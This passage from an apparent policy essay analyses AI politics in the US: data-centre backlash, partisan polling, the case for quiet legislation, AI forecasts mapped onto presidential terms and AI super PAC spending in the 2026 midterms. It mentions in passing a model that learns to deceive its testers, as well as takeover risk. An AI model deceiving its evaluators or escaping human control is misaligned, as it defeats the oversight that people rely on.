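Voters can also oppose a data centre without thinking about dangerous AI. In the August survey, 65% of Americans opposed construction in their communities. When the researchers asked opponents why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry.

The two attitudes are still connected. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. Silver argues in *Why does everyone hate data centers?* (2026) that much of the public's uncertainty about AI has turned into anxiety about these buildings. People can see a data centre, and a town council can vote on it, but neither is true of a model that has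 learned to deceive its testers.

Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), drawing on reporting by Politico, counts 659 Democratic advertisements about data centres in the midterm cycle, up from none between 2020 and 2024. It says the safety side succeeded by turning an abstract fear of extinction into concern about jobs, children's safety and data centres.

That success may matter little to someone worried about loss of control, because a city's ban on data centres does nothing about how companies test their models. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes most technology regulation, notes that 21 of the measures voters passed were in Ohio and that some only required approval or addressed zoning. It also mentions Google's $15 billion data centre expansion in Malaysia when discussing the effects of the backlash.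 Moving computers abroad would not make a dangerous model safer, and it could make the model harder for American officials to inspect.

Many people are concerned about advanced AI itself. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Daily Sabah's *Americans across party lines want AI kept under human control*). But voters who want this can still choose a senator based on other issues, such as petrol prices.

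The claim that voters do not choose candidates based on advanced AI holds up fairly well, but it doesn't follow that elections matter little for AI policy. Smith (2025) points out in *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* that Trump barely mentioned AI during his 2024 campaign. The day after his inauguration, he stood beside OpenAI's chief executive to announce a $500 billion investment, and he later worked to block state restrictions on the industry. An issue that few voters considered can become a priority for the person they elect. Low salience is therefore a reason to spend less on advertisements about AI and more on learning what candidates and their advisers think.

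### The argument for quiet legislation

Other people want AI to stay out of campaigns because they fear what would happen if voters did care. In a 2026 online discussion, one participant complained that AI safety had alienated Trump's supporters by siding with the Democrats. Another replied that advocates' choices had mattered less than the way American politics works. He argued that with only two large parties, and primaries that decide who represents each of them, almost any issue that attracts enough attention will divide them. He expected AI to attract that attention by 2028 if the technology kept improving. He thought advocates could not stop AI from becoming partisan, so they should try to delay that attention and pass useful laws in the meantime.

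He meant what some writers call Secret Congress, the bipartisan lawmaking that happens when the public isn't paying attention. A senator can give the other party a win more easily if no primary opponent will run an advertisement about it. Advocates taking this approach would brief committee staff, look for must-pass bills, and avoid asking candidates to make speeches about extinction. The chip controls that members of both parties want to attach to the annual defence bill fit this approach well.

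Another person in a similar discussion thought a presidential candidate who mentioned AI safety in a speech would harm the cause, because the candidate would be using the speech to attack the other party. Herd answered that this is less true in a primary, where candidates mostly try to beat members of their own party. He also suggested that advocates focus on conservatives, so that Democrats do not take up the issue alone.

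Political science offers some support for the worry about presidents and presidential candidates. In *Dividers, Not Uniters* (2008), Frances Lee found that Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 split more along party lines on issues the president had put on the agenda, partly because his success or failure affects the standing of both parties. Trump has already made AI one of his issues. If Lee's finding applies to AI, he may have done more to make it partisan than any safety group could.

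### Is AI becoming a partisan issue?

Until recently, polls showed little partisan split over AI. The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll found nearly identical levels of concern in both parties, as Pew had in 2025. A June poll by the communications firm Narrative Strategies found that 36% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans were more afraid than excited about AI.

Pew Research Center has asked Americans about their concern since 2021, so its figures are better for judging change. The table gives figures from Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) for the share in each party who were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

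| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | −14 points |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | −13 points |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | −9 points |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | +1 point |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | +7 points |

The near-tie of 2025 now looks like the point where two opposite trends crossed. Since 2023, concern has risen from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Views among moderates in both parties have not changed significantly. One would expect this pattern if the most committed partisans were starting to take their view of AI from their party.

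However, the 2026 campaigns can't have caused most of this shift. The gap moved 20 points between 2023 and 2026, and 14 of those had come by the 2025 survey. Trump's return to office and his embrace of the AI industry fit the timing better, though a poll cannot identify the cause.

Democrats and Republicans are much closer on particular policies. In July 2026, 85% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans nationally favoured a new federal agency to oversee AI, according to *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the Program for Public Consultation, a University of Maryland survey group. Similarly, 82% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans supported making AI programs pass a government test before they take critical decisions about people, such as whom to hire. These answers might change if party leaders took opposite sides, since most voters have never had to choose between such a rule and their party.

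Voters also disagree about who should write the rules. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll in which eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to AI. But 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee it, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. The fight over preemption could therefore divide people who agree that AI needs rules.

In the NBC exit poll, voters who rated AI as important to their vote backed Democrats by 65% to 33%, but this could happen even if the parties agreed completely about AI policy. Pew found that 54% of Democratic voters and 34% of Republican voters called AI very important to their vote. If every voter wanted the same AI law, and 54% of voters supported Democrats and 46% supported Republicans, Democrats would still make up 65% of the people who called AI very important (0.54 × 0.54 = 0.29, out of a total of 0.45).

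Many of these people also had other reasons to vote Democratic, such as prices or the war in Iran. Most Republicans in the CBS exit poll opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

The difference in salience matters because it gives Democratic politicians more to gain from an AI law, but it is moderate by the standards of American politics. Pew found a 20-point gap on AI, compared with 51 points on the environment and climate, which 66% of Democratic voters and 15% of Republican voters called very important. Advocates of quiet legislation fear that AI will become as partisan an issue as climate policy, but so far the gap is much smaller.

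Few Americans in the September poll also gave either party an advantage on AI, although 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling the issue. A Republican-aligned memo has urged the party to recover voters' trust on AI, which suggests that some Republicans see the party's position as a weakness. Nazzaro and Frazin report that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development", but said in 2026 that it would stop issuing new data-centre permits. He still lost his election. On this issue, public pressure pushed some Republicans towards the Democrats' position.

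Politicians and campaigners may still make AI a partisan fight, even where voters in both parties agree. A December 2025 poll for the progressive group Demand Progress found that 81% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy. The group nevertheless used the poll to press Democratic leaders to fight Republicans, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). On election night, Jon Ossoff said technology tycoons were building bunkers and warning that their own AI risked human extinction. If a leading Democratic contender keeps linking the risk of extinction to billionaires, many of whom support Trump, Republicans who also fear extinction may find it harder to say so.

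### Can advocates keep AI out of politics?

Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) predicted in March that AI's political salience would grow to match the scale of investment in it and its effects on society. If that is right, silence from safety groups would do very little to delay that growth. Public interest in data centres supports the prediction. By August 2026, Google searches for the term were running at about 3.5 times their 2025 level, according to Silver, as companies built more data centres near people's homes. Safety groups did not cause that construction, and they had no control over the breach at Hugging Face or the president's televised announcements of AI policy.

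The case for delay also contains a tension. Its defender says advocates have little influence over whether AI becomes partisan, because technological progress will make AI more salient, and that salience will make it partisan. Yet he asks the same advocates to hold salience back. They could avoid adding to it, which might make a small difference, but they can't stop a union from campaigning about lost jobs.

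Low public attention also helps industry. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper studied how several rich countries made rules on corporate takeovers and found that organized business usually got its way when voters paid little attention. AI policy has followed this pattern more than once. The moratorium on state AI laws, which the industry wanted, failed in the Senate only after it became a public fight, whereas a few phone calls were enough to get Trump to cancel the May 2026 signing of his order on vetting models.

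Public anger gives legislators a reason to resist such calls. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Biden, told reporters after the midterms that members of Congress would be more afraid of opposing voters than of the industry's political spending. He works for a progressive advocacy group and wants this to be true, but both parties' retreat on data centres suggests he has a point.

Supporters of quiet legislation can blame public attention for Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte had not accepted. But Trahan also had less reason to compromise because her party had just won both chambers, and the original bill had not come to a vote when public attention was lower.

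Leicht's point about burdensome proposals applies here too. Working quietly suits a proposal to fund the federal AI standards centre better than one to create a power to stop a company from training a model. The industry would lobby against that power whether or not voters were watching, and legislators would need public support to resist. Advocates of the smaller measures have most of 2027 to try to pass them quietly, though the presidential debates that begin that year will make this harder.

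## Which presidential term the critical decisions will fall in

Whether to brief Trump's officials or his possible successors depends partly on when the critical decisions about AI will be made, which nobody knows. Few of the many published AI forecasts use dates that match presidential terms, and nearly all are about when some kind of AI will exist. A president may have to make the important decisions about it years earlier or later. The forecasts are still the best place to start. The relevant periods are the rest of Trump's term, which ends on 20 January 2029; the next term, which ends on 20 January 2033; and everything afterwards.

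### The newest forecasts, sorted by term

The largest recent change came on 10 November 2026 from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. A company has one when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Trump's term runs through 2028, so their chance of such AI arriving while he is president must be at least that high. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

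Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR thought Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Even in the group's most aggressive model, the chance of an AI-driven speed-up this large by November had been less than 4%. When the group extrapolated several trends, most results put the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028, well inside Trump's term. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods draw heavily on data from one company. METR could not publish some of those data, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言*, and the group warned that it might have made modelling errors in its hurry.

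Other well-informed people have moved in the same direction. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but says that without a slowdown he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, according to HeadTopics. By superintelligence he means AI powerful enough to overthrow a government.

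*AI 2040*, which Herd cited in his case for concentrating on the next president, came from the same group that now expects a superhuman researcher in 2027, which weakens his case somewhat. But the group's forecasts have moved from one side of the next inauguration to the other before. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. An automated coder is a lower bar than a superhuman researcher. It is an AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. Three months later, he expected a harder milestone in 2027.

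The companies' own dates also fall mostly in Trump's term. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. This is a target rather than a probability estimate, and OpenAI has reasons to sound confident to investors. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of an AI that builds its successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026).

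Larger groups of forecasters expect later dates. In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools many people's predictions, was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", a single system that passes a set of tests including a conversation, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The median for the "first general AI system", which must also do things such as assemble a model car, was October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's April and May survey of its expert panel, which asked about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree such AI existed before 2100 and, if so, a median year of 2050. Together these imply roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) by 2050. The institute has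 since said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

A median alone doesn't give the probability of each presidential term. Two people could share the October 2032 median while one gave Trump's term 45% and the other gave it 5%. The most likely year can mislead too. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set their scenario in the year they thought most likely, although their medians were later, and many news outlets reported the scenario as a firm prediction.

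In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) converted one full forecast into presidential terms. He used Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It gave 28% to Trump's term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to later terms. The next term got a larger share than Trump's even though Kokotajlo's most likely single year was 2028, which falls in Trump's term. The bar is the same as for automating all white-collar work in the November update, so the group's 35–65% for 2027 alone reflects a real change in the forecast, though the newer figure is based more explicitly on the assumption that nobody slows down.

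Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038. He gives it about a 10% chance of arriving within three years and 20% within five, which implies about a 10% chance that it arrives during Trump's term. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives similar figures for AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs: 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The table shows the probability each forecast implies for each presidential term, with bounds where the published dates don't coincide with an inauguration.

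| Forecast | What has to exist | Before 20 January 2029 | From then to 20 January 2033 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | At least 35–65% | Unknown | Unknown |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI that builds its successor unaided | About 60% | Unknown share of the other 40% | Unknown share of the other 40% |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 28% | 35% | 37% |
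| Alexander, undated | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25–50% | At most 25% | At least 50% |
| Ord, early 2026 | Transformative AI | About 10% | 10–40% | 50–80% |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | Over 50% | Unknown | Unknown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | At most 50% | Unknown | Just under 50% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Unknown | Unknown | At least 60% |

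Much of the spread arises because the forecasts are for different events, listed in the second column. A system that can do AI research may not be able to replace a lawyer or assemble a model car. The research milestones are the most relevant to someone worried about October 2028, because that example begins with a system that can improve itself. Forecasters also expect those milestones soonest.

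### When the decisions come

Three hypothetical forecasters illustrate how much it can matter whether strategy is based on when transformative AI arrives or on when the critical decisions are made. The early forecaster gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving in Trump's term, 25% in the next term and 25% later. For the same periods, the middle forecaster gives 25%, 35% and 40%, and the late forecaster gives 5%, 10% and 85%. If they considered only arrival, the early forecaster would concentrate on incumbents, the middle forecaster would concentrate on the 2028 race, and the late forecaster would mostly build things that will still be useful in 2040.

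If AI arrived in the summer of 2028, the company would have to decide almost immediately whether to use it to build something stronger, but a treaty with China, or a rule on how much authority AI may have over weapons, could easily take until after the inauguration. If 40% of the decisions that follow an arrival in Trump's term fall to his successor, the early forecaster's 50% divides into 30% for Trump and 20% for the next president. The full split becomes 30%, 45% and 25%, so the next president matters more than Trump. For this forecaster, that is true whenever more than a quarter of those decisions fall to Trump's successor.

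Some of the critical decisions will be made before transformative AI arrives. Trump's export rules will affect how many chips China has in 2031, and the courts' response to the Fable directive may influence what a later president dares to order. The plan behind *AI 2040* has the United States and China monitor each other's data centres, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the verification equipment would take one to two years to get ready. A president who wanted to sign such an agreement in early 2029 would need the work to begin in 2027 or early 2028, under Trump.

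Suppose that 30% of the decisions about AI that arrives in the next term are made before that term begins. In the middle forecaster's split, the share of decisions in Trump's term then rises from 25% to 35.5%, the next term's share falls from 35% to 24.5%, and the share after January 2033 stays at 40%. The two terms would be equal if only a seventh of those decisions came early. The table applies each correction separately and then both together. All the numbers are illustrative, and for simplicity nothing moves into or out of the period after January 2033.

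| Forecaster | Arrival (Trump's term / next term / later) | 40% of decisions come late | 30% of decisions come early | Both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50 / 25 / 25 | 30 / 45 / 25 | 57.5 / 17.5 / 25 | 37.5 / 37.5 / 25 |
| Middle | 25 / 35 / 40 | 15 / 45 / 40 | 35.5 / 24.5 / 40 | 25.5 / 34.5 / 40 |
| Late | 5 / 10 / 85 | 3 / 12 / 85 | 8 / 7 / 85 | 6 / 9 / 85 |

With both corrections, a forecaster who expects AI early should care equally about Trump and his successor, even if they think AI is twice as likely to arrive under Trump.

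In a post for the newsletter Multiplier, Trevor Levin argues that people should forecast when the most important decisions will be made, and that those decisions will be spread over time, with no single deadline. He uses estimates from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who gives a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031. Greenblatt assigns 15% of the importance of decisions to the years before 2029, 25% to 2029–2032, 20% to 2033–2036 and 40% to the years after 2036. On his view, more of the important decisions come after AI research is fully automated than before.

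*Plan A* would spread the critical decisions out even further. In its recommended course, Washington and Beijing agree on joint controls in the late 2020s, let development speed up in the early 2030s, and pause it in the mid-2030s with AI at the level of top human geniuses. Around 2040, they hand final control over matters such as nuclear weapons to AI they have good reason to trust. Three or four American presidents would have to keep to this plan. The plan is aspirational, but any serious slowdown would also postpone later systems and the decisions about them. Trump's choice about whether to slow development therefore affects how many of the remaining decisions his successor gets to make. The November forecasts can't account for this because they assume no slowdown.

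How many important decisions are left for a later president also depends on what goes wrong. Mowshowitz distinguishes the arrival of a capable system from a point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. If the point of no return comes within months of the system's arrival, as he and others fear, few important decisions are left. If the main problem is lost jobs, many are left, because adoption may be slow. Alexander thinks there is only a 25% chance that AI would be doing even half of knowledge-work jobs within three years of becoming able to do 90% of them, and a 50% chance within ten. An advocate worried about takeover should therefore put more weight on Trump's term than one worried about unemployment, even if they accept the same forecast dates.

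### How much a presidential election weighs

The chance that a term contains the critical decisions is one of four factors that determine how much an election is worth to an advocate. Their product gives the election's weight:

W = T × O × E × D

T is the chance that the critical period falls in the term after the election. O is the chance that the president's office, rather than a company, Congress or another country, is decisive during that period. E is the chance that the advocate's effort changes who holds the office or what that person does. D is the difference such a change makes, as a share of everything at stake.

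If T is 35%, O is 60%, E is 0.1% and D is 20%, the product is 0.0042%, or about 4 parts in 100,000 of everything at stake. This is small, but it would be a lot for one person to affect whether advanced AI goes well by that much. The next table changes one factor at a time. T runs from the lowest to the highest figure for the next term in the table of three forecasters, and the other ranges are rough guesses.

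| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Weight of the election, in parts per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T: the critical period falls in this term | 7% | 35% | 45% | 0.8 to 5.4 |
| O: the president's office is decisive | 30% | 60% | 90% | 2.1 to 6.3 |
| E: the effort changes the holder or the policy | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.4 to 42 |
| D: the difference this makes | −10% | 20% | 40% | −2.1 to 8.4 |

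Doubling any factor doubles the product, so the conclusion is most sensitive to the most uncertain factor. That factor is E, which could easily be 100 times higher for the person who drafts a front-runner's AI policy than for a volunteer for a long-shot candidate. Measuring what campaign work achieves would therefore improve the estimate more than another timelines forecast would.

D is the only factor that can be negative. An advocate might help elect someone who turns out to be worse, or convince a president that AI is powerful and prompt him to race faster. Suppose one candidate would handle AI better than the other, and an advocate is 60% sure which. The expected benefit of helping the preferred candidate win is only a fifth of the gap between them, because the 40% chance of being wrong has to be subtracted from the 60% chance of being right. If the advocate is only 50% sure, the expected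 benefit is zero.

The same formula can compare the next president's term with Trump's. If the office matters equally in both terms and a change of policy makes the same difference, the comparison depends only on T and E. Across the three forecasters and the corrections, the next term's chance ranges from 0.3 to 4 times that of Trump's term. Personal access can vary even more. Someone with friends in the Commerce Department and no contacts in any campaign might be ten times as effective now, while a former aide to a Democratic front-runner might be ten times as effective in 2027 and 2028. People like these should usually work where they have access, whatever they think of the forecasts. Timelines matter more for people without such connections, or with enough money to work in both places.

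### The handover between presidents

The decisions might also fall in the 74 days between the election and the inauguration, while Trump still holds the powers of the office. In 2026, each of the leading companies took about that long to release a new flagship model. AFP reported that OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Mowshowitz discussed GPT-6.2 Astra in *AI #195* on 19 November, 77 days later. According to *2027*, a personal blog post by The Random Archivist, OpenAI rated the newer model's capability for AI self-improvement as "High". A president-elect could hear about one model in a first classified briefing and take office when its successor is already in use.

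If METR is right about Anthropic, the company now makes as much progress in 74 days, the length of the handover, as it would have made in about five months at the historical rate. Progress can also be measured by the length of task that AI can complete, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says has been doubling roughly every four months. At that pace, it would grow by about half during the handover.

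The new administration won't be ready on its first day either. A president has about 4,000 political posts to fill, and roughly 1,300 of them need Senate approval. The 9/11 Commission found that President George W. Bush, like presidents before him, did not have his team in place until at least six months after he took office. The dispute over the 2000 election had also cut his transition roughly in half. Adding six months to the 74 days between election and inauguration gives more than eight months in which the government is changing hands or short of senior staff. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it would roughly quadruple in that time.

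The transition can start late. In 2024, Trump's team signed its agreement with the White House on 26 November, leaving officials 55 days to brief it before the inauguration. The law now gives both candidates access to transition support if neither has conceded within five days of the election, so a dispute like that of 2000 should delay the transition less. Vance would probably lose the least time if he won, because he already receives intelligence briefings as vice president and could keep some of Trump's officials.

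If a critical decision were equally likely to come on any day between early December 2026 and January 2033, the chance of it falling in the 74-day transition would be about 3%, and in the longer period about 11%. A 3% chance is too low to organise a whole strategy around, but preparation takes few resources, since each nominee can set up a transition team with government support before the election and submit names early for security clearances. Advocates who want officials in place by February 2029 could start finding suitable people in both parties in 2027.

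Civil servants who stay through the change can also help. For example, staff at the federal AI standards centre who have tested a company's models under Trump would know what to tell the next commerce secretary. They are most useful if somebody has recorded what the company told the outgoing administration, which is a small thing to ask of officials in late 2028.

### Should early scenarios count for more than their probability?

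Some advocates would give Trump's term extra weight whatever its probability. Levin takes two arguments for this from Greenblatt. If AI arrives soon, few people will have prepared for it, so each of them will have more influence. An extra person would add less if it takes longer, because world leaders and many others will probably have turned to the problem. People who assume an early arrival can also target their work better, because they probably know which companies will build the AI, by what methods and under which political leaders.

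Levin quantifies this by giving decisions before 2029 triple weight and those after 2036 one-third weight. Greenblatt's split of 15%, 25%, 20% and 40% then becomes about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%, so Trump's term goes from the smallest share to the largest. Levin applies this to someone who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree and be 40% more effective in every later year. The degree is worthwhile without the weighting but not with it, because the student would miss the period when help counts most.

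Levin's conclusion depends mostly on the multiplier of three, which he admits may be completely wrong. He adapted it from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question. Trump's term overtakes the next one at any multiplier above 1.67 (25 divided by 15), so his conclusion holds at a multiplier of two but not at 1.5. Greenblatt's split also dates from before the METR estimate. Raising the share for Trump's term from 15% to 25%, with the next term still at 25%, would make the two terms equal without any multiplier.

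The case against this weighting is that people can change less when time is short. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. In the 2027 world, money would be hard to spend well because there would be little time to hire and train people. In the later worlds, advocates would have more resources and a better idea of what they want. The note cites historical growth of 10–25% a year in the effective altruism community. At that rate, the community would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027.

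Forethought also estimates how good the future would be without an AI takeover, since preventing one matters more if the world that follows is a good one. Its two estimators judged that future to be 29% and 54% more valuable if automation comes in 2035 rather than 2027. Very fast development makes it more likely that a handful of people end up in control, and very slow development gives China more time to overtake the United States, which they think would also concentrate power. They warn that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. Even so, an advocate who can reduce the risk of takeover by slightly more in an early scenario may do more good by preparing for a later one.

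They think researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately should probably plan for short timelines if their aim is to prevent takeover. Funders should plan for dates closer to 2035, and people trying to improve the world after a successful transition should plan for later still. They note that backing candidates for state or junior national office makes most sense if AI comes in 2035 or 2045, because some of those candidates will have reached more powerful positions by then.

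Dividing Levin's multiplier of three by Forethought's 1.29 or 1.54 gives about 2.3 or 1.9. Both are above 1.67, so Trump's term still takes priority for someone who can start immediately and mainly fears takeover. This calculation is crude because Forethought compares 2027 with 2035 rather than with the next presidential term. A funder has less reason to start from a multiplier of three.

Ord thinks governments and academics prepare too little for AI arriving early, but that people already working on AI risk may prepare for it too much. If transformative AI comes in 2035, two presidential terms will have ended since 2026, and Trump will have been out of office for years. Ord would therefore be less willing to compromise his values to please those now in power, or to make claims that will discredit him if nothing dramatic happens by 2029. If a safety group seeking influence with Trump's officials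 told them that AI would overturn the world before the 2028 election, and it didn't, the group would have a harder time with the next administration.

A commenter under Ord's post replied that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI comes later, while the reverse is less often true. In politics, this holds for only some work. A tested draft of an emergency order would be as useful to the next president as to Trump. So would an official who understands model evaluations, if the new administration kept that person. A friendship with one of Trump's advisers might not be as useful under the next president.

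The best strategy therefore depends largely on how quickly someone can act. A former Republican staffer who can get a meeting about model testing next month should probably take it, even if there is only a 25% chance that the critical decisions come before 2029. If a foundation needs a year to choose its grants and its grantees need another year to hire, it would miss most of Trump's remaining term. It would do better to pay for people and proposals that will be ready when the presidential nominees start planning their transitions in 2028.

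## Whether campaign money and effort change AI policy

How much an election matters to an advocate depends heavily on how likely campaign work is to change who holds the office or what that person does. The 2026 midterms were the first large test of this for AI. Spending can change who wins, what candidates say about AI, or how members vote. So far the evidence is mostly about who wins, because the new Congress has not voted on anything yet and nobody knows what the candidates would have said without the spending.

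### What the two networks spent

Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and one national rulebook, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won. Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. NDTV Profit reported these results when two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled, including Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith's in Mississippi. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) listed seven Democratic Senate gains the morning after the election, with only Alaska and Mississippi undecided, and Democrats gained nine seats in all. Hyde-Smith therefore appears to have lost, which would leave Leading the Future with at most 42 wins.

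Leading the Future's donors include Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. The network said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee reported raising only $50.3 million directly in its filing, according to HR NEWS (2026). On the other side, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million, Axios reported.

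Reports disagree about how much of Public First's money came from Anthropic. Scripps News says the company supplied half of the $80 million raised by the summer, but a person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing beyond its first $20 million, which would be a quarter of the total. Sledge reported that Anthropic gave its money on the condition that it not be used on elections. This condition has a limited effect because the gift can free other donors' money for campaigns.

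The totals look much smaller in Federal Election Commission (FEC) records. Super PACs must report their independent expenditures, which are payments for messages that openly support or oppose a federal candidate. The table compares these with the overall totals. Leading the Future's primary-spending figure comes from TechCrunch, as relayed in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Public First's figure is the $50.7 million that Sledge found both networks had spent on primaries, minus Leading the Future's share.

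| What the figure covers | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Primaries | $27.4 million | About $23.3 million |
| General election, to 26 October | $7.4 million | $1.1 million |
| Sum of the two | $34.8 million | About $24.4 million |
| Reported total for the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |

Much of the gap is probably spending on staff, polling, state races and issue ads, which nonprofits often don't have to report to the FEC. Transfers also complicate the count. Public First gave $3 million to another committee that supported Scott Wiener in California, and that committee would report the spending as its own.

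Counts of total AI super PAC spending also differ. The research group OpenSecrets put the super PACs' spending on congressional races at $43.3 million, according to an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026) and updated in mid-July. Transformer had already counted more than $50 million by late June. Transformer's *About This Tracker* says the tracker covers a hand-picked set of committees with known ties to the industry, so its total depends on which committees it includes.

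### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future won 85% of its races and Public First 59%, but they chose different kinds of race. In the Texas primaries of March 2026, Leading the Future spent $747,550 on Chris Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* points out that these races were never close, since both candidates won more than half the vote and avoided a run-off. All three of Public First's Texas candidates went to run-offs.

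Suppose one network backs ten candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning, and its money raises that to 96%. It can expect 9.6 wins, but its money adds only 0.1 of them. Another network backs ten candidates who each have a 50% chance, and its money raises that to 55%. It can expect 5.5 wins, and its money adds 0.5 of them, five times as many as the network with the better record.

Most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana each lost after the network spent over $500,000 on them. The network also misjudged some seats as safe. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* had called Flint's district reliably Republican.

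These losses don't show that the money had no effect. Republicans lost almost every close race, and the Republicans Leading the Future backed might have done worse without its money. To estimate the effect, we would need to compare the supported candidates with similar ones whom neither network supported, and the networks didn't choose candidates with that comparison in mind.

### The Democratic primary in New York's 12th district

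The race that drew the most AI money was for Representative Jerry Nadler's open Manhattan seat. The district is so Democratic that the winner of the June primary was almost certain to enter Congress. One candidate, Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former Palantir engineer, had led the effort to pass New York's RAISE Act, which makes large AI companies report on their safeguards against "catastrophic" risks that could injure more than 50 people. Leading the Future opposed the original bill and made Bores its first target. It accepted the modified version that became law but kept opposing him, according to Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*.

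One of the network's attacks on Bores was that he had worked for Palantir, although a Palantir co-founder was among its donors. Bores said he had left over the company's work on immigration enforcement. His rivals also used the money spent on his behalf against him. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, told him he was caught in a "civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent about $8.2 million against Bores. Estimates of spending for him range from $13 million to $19.4 million, depending on which groups they count. FEC records show about $13.2 million from the Public First network. *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election* (Nguyen, 2026) reaches $19.4 million by adding two other super PACs. One began with a large donation from a single Anthropic employee, and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen created the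 other. NDTV Profit reports $15 million for Public First, a figure that may include spending not in the FEC records.

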